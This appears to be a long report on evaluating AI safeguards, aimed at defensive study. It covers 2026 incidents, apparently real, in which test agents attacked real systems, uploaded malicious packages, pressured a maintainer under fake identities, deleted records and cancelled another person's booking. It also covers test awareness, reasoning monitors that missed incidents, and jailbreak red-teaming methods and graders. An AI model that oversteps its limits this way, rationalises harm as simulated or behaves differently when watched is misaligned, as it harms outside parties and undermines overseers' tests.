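After its July disclosures, Anthropic filtered roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The filter flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

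Usage data can show how often a known problem occurs. The notes on Mythos Preview report that monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, and transferring data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. At a million responses a day, this would mean up to 100 evaded restrictions and two unauthorised transfers daily. The rates include only what the monitors catch. A new product has no usage data, and a customer whose contract forbids data retention supplies none.

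A model's account of what it is doing may also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed its most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which were switched off for that test, would have blocked the incident.

Incident reports come from the people affected, journalists or the organisation responsible. The harm they describe has already happened, so nobody needs to argue that it is possible. An evaluator reconstructs the situation without real victims and runs it again.

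TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes such a reconstruction. In August ABC News reported that a man called Bird had asked an assistant running on the agent software OpenClaw to get him into a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether it could move him up. The assistant cancelled the reservation of the person at the top without being told to.

The security company Aikido then built a simulated booking system with a related flaw. The website let people book only a week ahead, but a program that contacted the system directly could bypass the limit. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, did this in nine of ten conversations, including five in which it did so after the user's first message. This shows that the gym case wasn't a one-off, though ten conversations on one invented website can't establish how often agents do this elsewhere.

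Tests built this way cover only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed and reported. They may also become less effective over time. Anthropic published the full transcript of its worst incident so that others could study it, but later models might train on the transcript and recognise the scenario.

### The accidents of 2026

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. One outside partner built all the exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and nothing in the prompts limited where it could look. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal when testing capability. Seven runs went wrong, each after 10 to 34 hours of active work.

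Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real.

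In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It had changed its mind by September, after altering the evidence and re-running the models from points midway through the transcripts. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued even when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

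In the UK institute's incident, by contrast, the internet access was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge with the developers' cybersecurity filters off. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It stopped the tests within about an hour and later found 19 actions against real people and organisations.

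| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm from any of the attempts. Mythos 5 clearly stands out, but its nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

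The institute had given no instruction to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. These problems can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Still, Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

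Most companies won't ask an agent to attack a computer with its safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases closer to office work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

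Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than its earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by a model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents disclosed over the summer.

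A model without tools can still cause an accident by guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all questions. If two hypothetical models each get 60 of 100 questions right, one with a rate of 60% gives 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and one with a rate of 5% gives two. For a nursing student asking about an unfamiliar drug, that difference could matter more than which model knows more facts.

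### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This can make most of the methods above less reliable, because they use behaviour in a test to predict behaviour in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise tests. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

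A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tries to measure how often models do act on it by having an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this process linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three slightly earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% figure gives readers a reason to doubt the audit but doesn't help them correct its results.

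Testers can estimate how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offers an easy way to cheat and added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This suggests that the newer model behaves better when it is told that its behaviour is being measured. But peralice tried the sentence on only one task and calls the work very tentative.

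A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make its behaviour worse. Mythos 5 used the idea that its surroundings were simulated to justify attacking real systems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK incident in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

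They therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The accidents of 2026 suggest that models don't reliably distinguish simulations from reality. If they did, it would be a good defence to say that a model which attacks a simulated person has done nothing wrong.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because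 they recognise the test. Anthropic has some evidence for improved training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the models recognise the test.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by using plausible files and tools that give consistent results. This gets harder as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies, and realism also creates risks. For example, UK AISI gave its agents internet access partly because a real attacker would have it. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its tests, including tighter internet controls and monitoring while a test runs.

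Researchers can also look inside the model. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, the evaluation company Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model's awareness of being tested increasingly undermines tests that measure only its outputs. With access to the activations, researchers can look for awareness that the model doesn't mention, or suppress it and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic tried suppressing it, some measures of good behaviour got worse, which suggests that awareness had been improving the results. However, a model might represent its suspicion in a way that researchers don't know how to suppress.

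Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but is becoming less informative. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to changes in how the model worded them.

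A downstream company can repeat peralice's comparison even though it can't inspect the model's activations. The nursing company could give its file agent the same task with and without telling it that this is a test. If the agent loses fewer records when told, the company should expect its other test results to look better than the agent's everyday work. If it loses as many either way, knowing about the test may not affect the agent, or the agent may have recognised the test both times.

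## Writing test requests and deciding what counts as a failure

Once testers know which harms the safeguards must prevent, they need requests to send and a rule for scoring the answers. Different choices of requests and rule can produce very different attack success rates for the same safeguards. Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI described their choices in detail when they compared leading models in July 2026. They built two sets of 180 harmful requests, each split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

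### Harmful requests

Some requests ask for information that would be harmful to give anyone, while others are harmful only because of what the person plans to do with the answer. For example, if someone asks a chatbot where to buy rat poison to put in a neighbour's tea, the model is right to refuse, but the person can ask again without mentioning the neighbour.

The requests in the first FAR.AI set, DeepHarm, are technical, don't state an intent, and ask for information with little or no legitimate use. Those in the second, Propensity, are less technical, and their wording makes the harmful purpose obvious. Timm and colleagues sent every request to each of four models ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. All 17 failures were on DeepHarm requests, 15 of them from Grok 4.5. A test using only openly malicious requests would have found no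 failures at this stage.

To build DeepHarm, Timm and colleagues divided each domain into six subdomains, such as bacterial pathogens and toxins. A jailbroken open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) generated 15 requests for each subdomain, then removed statements of intent and anything that made a request sound legitimate. Three other open-weight models rated the results, because commercial models often refused to. People reviewed the disagreements and picked six requests per subdomain. Two outside experts rated each request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it went beyond ordinary dual-use work, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its content. The team revised the requests that fell short.

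The experts mostly agreed, except about chemistry and explosives, which overlap more with industry and teaching. As a check, the team asked the four tested models to classify each request and got 1,439 harmful ratings out of 1,440. A blocked question counted as a harmful rating, which makes this result less conclusive. Fable 5's filters had blocked every request in the test without jailbreaks, so its 360 ratings may show only that the filters blocked the classification question too. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak gives better protection against requests that may be harmless. Even if 18 of a domain's 72 requests were harmless, a jailbreak would still have to work on at least 36 of the other 54 to count as universal.

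People can also write the requests by hand. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology benchmark for which 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 requests. Each request needed unanimous approval over three rounds of review. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144. The writers varied the requests' length, tone and directness, and the apparent skill of the person asking, so that a model can't do well just by refusing anything that mentions weapons.

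Covering many subdomains matters because a high average refusal rate can hide a weakness in one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of BioTIER's harmful requests, the highest rate among 52 models. But a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the harmful requests that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme. A benchmark without it would not have revealed the weakness.

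Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme, for safety reasons, and there are similar reasons to keep a whole set of requests private. A list of well-chosen dangerous questions could help an attacker who doesn't know what to ask. A developer could also train its model on the list, deliberately or by accident, and the model might then refuse those requests without being any safer on others. SecureBio gives its requests only to AI developers and verified researchers who apply, according to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. It also holds some requests back, because the developers' own models are being tested. If a model does much better on the requests its developer has seen than on the held-back ones, it has probably trained on them.

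Keeping test requests secret makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the requests are harmful. As a compromise, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 harmful requests in *FORTRESS* and kept a second set private.

### Legitimate requests

DeepHarm and Propensity contain no legitimate requests, so they can't measure false blocks. Fable 5 was still blocking almost all biology questions during the July test, so its strong biology result can't show how well its safeguards distinguish a student from someone building a weapon.

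Harmless questions are most useful for measuring false blocks when they are close to something dangerous, because hardly any safeguard stops a question about photosynthesis. Knight and colleagues paired every harmful request in FORTRESS with a legitimate one on a similar subject. One pair concerns a famous robbery in 1950, and the legitimate version asks what happened.

Among the models they tested, which are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score (14 out of 100) but refused 21.8% of the legitimate requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.6% of them but scored 78, the highest risk. BioTIER found a similar pattern in newer models. Most answered more than 98% of the legitimate requests, but Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious, answered only 76.3%. Its false blocks were concentrated in subjects next to dangerous ones, so they are probably weak evidence of how it treats ordinary biology homework.

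This tradeoff can change over time. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the harmful requests, up from 45.5% in May, while the share of legitimate requests it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals of harmful requests fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Scores from this kind of benchmark therefore need to be reported with the test date as well as the model name.

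BioTIER's legitimate requests tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its harmful ones, a weakness that pairing reduces. A filter that blocked every long, practical question might score quite well on both parts and still hinder legitimate laboratory work.

A refusal rate for harmful requests is also easy to quote on its own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's harmful requests, ranking second among 13 models. It acknowledges that a high refusal rate doesn't show the problems caused by refusing legitimate requests. The ranking also depends on which models are compared. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, eight Claude models refused more than 90% of harmful requests.

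### Refusal wording, general models and rubrics

The simplest grader searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts any answer without them as a success for the attacker. It misses answers that apologise and then give the harmful content anyway, and it wrongly counts answers that agree to the request but are useless. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows an answer that agrees to a bomb-making request and then gives a recipe for sauce.

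A general language model can instead read the answer and judge whether it is harmful, with or without written criteria. Some testers use a classifier trained for the purpose. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers from two old Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had read every answer and labelled 48 as successful attacks. Five of the graders did as follows:

| Grader | Successful attacks missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 |
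|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 |
| General model, yes or no, no stated criteria | 10 | 12 |
| General model, yes or no, written criteria | 9 | 8 |

The general model with written criteria agreed best with the human labels, but its lead over the version without criteria was small, and the two prompts also differed in other ways. When the model gave a score instead of a yes or no, written criteria reduced the misses from 16 to 7 but raised the false alarms from 16 to 24. The labels came from one person, who couldn't always tell whether an unfamiliar claim was true.

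There is stronger evidence that the choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. The HarmBench classifier rated attacks as successful on 4.4% of requests to Llama 2 and 1.9% of requests to Llama 3, while OpenAI's tool gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels showed little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and reviews from Llama 3, and OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

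The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only 5s did. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They recommend that testers state what they count as harmful, check the grader against a small human-labelled sample, and publish the grader's prompt, model version and cutoff. Comparing results from two graders is another precaution that takes little effort.

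None of those eight graders had a rubric written for the individual request. Such a rubric takes more work to prepare but leaves the grader less to decide. For each harmful request in FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response names specific materials. Three models from different developers answer the questions, and the majority decides. About 92% of the panel's positive verdicts matched human judgement, and the panel caught about 94% of the cases people had marked positive. It did hardly better than its best single member, so testers with little money could probably use one good judge instead.

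BioTIER's graders count a response as a failure to refuse if it contains the requested information, even if the response is incomplete or wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's refusal policy, but it would overstate how much useful help an attacker gets.

### Checking the graders

Timm and colleagues also wrote a rubric for each request, but a model did most of the work. The jailbroken model answered each request ten times. After discarding the unhelpful answers, the team had the model extract the main points from the rest and sort them into those that would help someone cause harm and those that wouldn't. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, then graded every answer in the test in three ways:

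| Grader | What it scores from 0 to 1 | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the answer does what the request asked | 0.75 |
| Relevance | How well it addresses the attacker's original goal | 0.75 |
| Rubric | The share of the rubric's harmful points that it contains | 0.5 |

An attack succeeds only if the answer passes all three. The relevance grader catches cases where a complicated jailbreak distorts the request and the model helps with something else. The rubric threshold is lower because an answer can be harmful without covering every point on the list. No grader checks whether the answer is correct, and a rubric drawn from one model's answers may include that model's mistakes.

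To test the graders, five FAR.AI red teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. They judged whether each answer was specific and relevant enough to be useful, but not whether it was accurate, because they were not experts in the five domains. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample and generally agreed with the first (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

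The automated graders' verdicts differed from the human labels on 84 answers. Reviewers reread those 84 without seeing either verdict and changed the human label on 18 of them. After these changes, the graders' verdicts matched the human labels on 89.0% of the 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 8 of 354 harmless answers as successes, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 real successes, a false-negative rate of 23.6%.

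These figures may slightly overstate how accurate the graders are. The reviewers rechecked only the answers on which the graders and the labels disagreed, so rechecking could raise the agreement from 86.0% but not lower it. The graders and the labels may both be wrong on some of the other 516 answers.

### What grading errors do to a result

If s is the real success rate of an attack, the average reported rate is:

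reported rate = s × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − s) × 0.023

The first part counts the real successes that the graders catch, and the second counts the false alarms.

| Real success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% | 3% |
| 80% | 62% | less than 1% |
| 100% | 76% | 0% |

When a safeguard is weak, the main problem is that graders miss successful attempts. At these error rates, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests for its reported success rate to average 75%, the threshold for calling it universal. In biology, where the graders missed 20 of 60 real successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would have an average reported success rate of only 67%. This might help explain why the July random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any model. It can't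 be the whole explanation, because expert testers had found ten against the earlier Grok 4.3. The graders presumably miss fewer successes from some jailbreaks than from others.

For a strong safeguard, false alarms matter more. If an attack really works on 1% of requests, three quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. These mistakes are still manageable because there are few enough reported successes for a person to read them all. Finding missed successes would mean reading the answers that the graders passed as harmless, which could number in the thousands.

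Timm and colleagues argue that the graders' errors don't affect their comparison between models. This is plausible for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the graders missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successes. The claim is harder to judge for the most robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because none of the 200 answers sampled from them was a real success according to the final labels. The check therefore couldn't measure how often the graders miss a harmful answer from either model. Researchers could test this by collecting harmful answers from versions of these models without safeguards and counting how many the graders catch.

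### Whether a jailbroken answer is worth having

An answer can pass every grader and still be wrong. If jailbreaks make models less competent, an effect called the jailbreak tax, a count of successful attacks exaggerates the danger.

It is hard to measure directly, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around the problem. They took questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and counted how many of the answers were right. If B is the model's normal accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, then:

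jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

The largest tax was a 92% loss of accuracy, enough to take a model from solving 94% of school mathematics problems to about 8%. The tax varied enormously between attacks, and some caused almost no loss. An attack's success at getting answers was a poor predictor of whether the answers were correct. Even a Llama model with 405 billion parameters generally lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

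A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion about larger models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks hide the request in a code, and more capable models are better at decoding it. The strongest attack, an automated search for text that gets past the filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

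The two results conflict less than they seem to. The largest performance losses in the 2025 study came from attacks in which another model rewrites the request, which can damage the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question intact once the model has decoded it. They also tried ten ways of prompting the jailbroken model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Rewriting attacks may therefore still greatly reduce performance on the newest models.

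Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their result makes the company's models look more dangerous, so they had no obvious incentive to exaggerate it. But they tested only one family of models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. They also had to assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

Timm and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which slightly overstates its finding. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. An attacker may therefore get an accurate answer to a factual question but noticeably worse work on a long project.

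Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The uplift model described earlier is already cautious, since it assumes that a jailbroken model is as helpful as an unprotected one. If the real loss on long projects is near 40%, that assumption overstates the risk from them, but a developer should have to measure the loss before claiming a lower risk.

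## Attacking the safeguards

Once a developer has test requests and a rule for scoring the answers, a red team can attack the safeguards. The developer first has to decide who will attack, what methods they will use, which safeguards they will face, what they will know about those safeguards, and when they will stop. These choices can change the result even if the safeguards stay the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the factors that can significantly affect the outcome.

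### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is a prompt or template that testers prepare in advance and send unchanged. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same thousand on two versions of a filter and compare the results, or check that an update hasn't made an old jailbreak work again. In an adaptive attack, testers watch how the safeguards respond and change their approach, as real attackers do.

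Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much the difference matters by attacking 12 published defences. Most of the defences' designers had tested them with fixed attacks or weak automated ones and reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences change the prompt to make the model focus more on its trusted instructions, much like the hardened system prompt described earlier for the nursing app. Against these two, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive search over 95%.

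Many of these defences were research prototypes or small filters, and the automated attacker could sometimes see a filter's confidence score, which real attackers usually can't. The 90% figure therefore doesn't describe the layered safeguards of a large developer. But it means that blocking nearly all fixed attacks is very little evidence that a defence can resist adaptive ones. An exercise that only replays a public list of jailbreaks is weak for this reason, and weaker still if the developer trained its filters on the same list.

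### Experts, bounties and automated search

Human experts can invent attacks that nobody has tried, but they are scarce and expensive. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A company that hires three experts shouldn't expect them to match the contestants' combined success rate.

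Automated attackers have improved since then. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe one in *GPT-Red* (2026), a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or web page. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks while rewarding other models for resisting them. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors did. Wallace and colleagues caution that people might still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The comparison couldn't measure that ability because the competition had set the scenarios in advance.

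*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares an automated search with manual testing by experts, using the same number of queries to one open-weight model. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. Equal query counts probably favour the automated search, since people put more thought into each query, and a comparison with equal spending might come out differently. Automated search also tends to find many versions of a single jailbreak. Wei and colleagues counter this by requiring the search to cover six categories and avoid near-duplicates. If an automated exercise produces hundreds of similar successes, it has probably found one flaw and missed others.

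A public bounty attracts people with a wide range of skills and costs little if they find nothing, but the developer can't control how hard they try or whether they attack at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because the others might have been using the free access for something else. If many participants rarely trigger a filter, that is therefore a sign of a weak bounty.

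As with behavioural tests, it makes sense to run the cheap automated search first and then pay people to look for what it missed.

### Layers, inside knowledge and bans

A red team that attacks one layer at a time can tell the developer which safeguard failed, but only an attack on the whole system can show what a user could get from it. UK AISI notes that evaluating all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so a developer may have to test the layers separately and then run a smaller exercise on the complete product. For an agent, the complete product includes its tools, and testers need to check its actions as well as its replies, as in the file-deletion test. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming services for agents, points out that an action can also have effects that the reply doesn't mention.

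Testers do better when they know how the safeguards work. One defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked relied partly on a hidden check. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the check and 95% when given full information. They recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, as is common in computer security, where designers assume that attackers will eventually learn the design. Informed testing may exaggerate what a novice could do alone, but it is more useful for most purposes because a novice can use a jailbreak published by someone better informed.

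Bans create a similar problem. Exempting testers from bans lets the work continue, but it makes an attack look easier than it is in practice unless the developer allows for the time attackers would lose to bans, as the example safety case does. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that defeated a defence human red teamers had fully beaten only once in thousands of hours. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. The result shows that the filter can be beaten, but not that a paying customer could keep access long enough to do it. A developer that relies on bans should run a second exercise with them switched on.

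### The first Constitutional Classifiers exercises

Several large exercises have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month bounty programme on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers in their first submission had passed and let them try once more.

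Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine of the 113 reports reached that level on more than six questions. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to match many rubric points.

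Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error. The system had kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output filter flagged the text. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the error.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to release. Anthropic then built an improved version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. On a set of machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the bounty participants had attacked the prototype, so their failure was not direct evidence about the improved version.

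In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by the classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours, but it excludes everyone who failed the first question. Including them, there were 13,960 users. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers: an automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week of the test.

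All four succeeded on the sixth or seventh day, so nobody would have succeeded if the exercise had ended after five days. Anthropic had added prizes of up to $20,000 on the third day, which may have contributed to their success. A developer should therefore set the budget and the stopping rule in advance, so that it can't stop whenever the results look good. It should also let the team continue after the first success, because finding one jailbreak doesn't show how many others there are.

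The right size for the budget is less clear. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. That is the right test for a safeguard that has to stop a well-funded group. In the hospital example, the safeguards only have to delay novices for about seven weeks, so an attack with an unlimited budget would be the wrong test, but a one-week exercise would be too short.

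### Positive controls

When a red team fails to break a model's safeguards, either the safeguards are strong or the team is weak. A positive control, in which the same team attacks a model that the developer knows to be vulnerable, helps to distinguish these explanations. The team uses the same requests, grader and budget for both models. Laboratories do something similar when they run a virus test on a sample known to contain the virus. If the test comes back negative, they don't trust its other negative results.

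Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the arithmetic. Let q₁ be the chance that the exercise finds a jailbreak if the safeguards are weak, and q₀ the chance that it finds one if they are adequate. After an exercise that finds nothing:

new odds that the safeguards are weak = old odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the developer thinks before the exercise that there is a 50% chance that its safeguards are weak. The numbers below are illustrative, and Kaur uses the first and last pairs.

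| Red team | q₁ | q₀ | Chance that the safeguards are weak, after no jailbreak is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds mainly against weak safeguards | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Rarely succeeds against anything | 10% | 5% | 49% |
| Succeeds equally often against weak and adequate safeguards | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The second team's failure is almost worthless, however many hours it worked. A positive control would reveal this by giving the developer an estimate of q₁. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system whose safeguards are already known to be adequate.

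The control should also resemble the real target. Almost any team can get harmful answers from a model without safeguards, so success there shows only that the requests and the grader work. A better control is an earlier version that experts have broken with some difficulty, or the current system with one layer switched off. Ideally the team wouldn't know which system was the control, so that it would try equally hard on both.

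Sharma and colleagues came close to this by replaying a random tenth of the bounty prompts on systems with different safeguards:

| System | Prompts that obtained harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The fall from 14% to 0.5% is good evidence that the classifiers stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. But about 84% of the prompts failed even on the unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. A full control would have let participants attack the unprotected model themselves, since they might have written quite different prompts for it.

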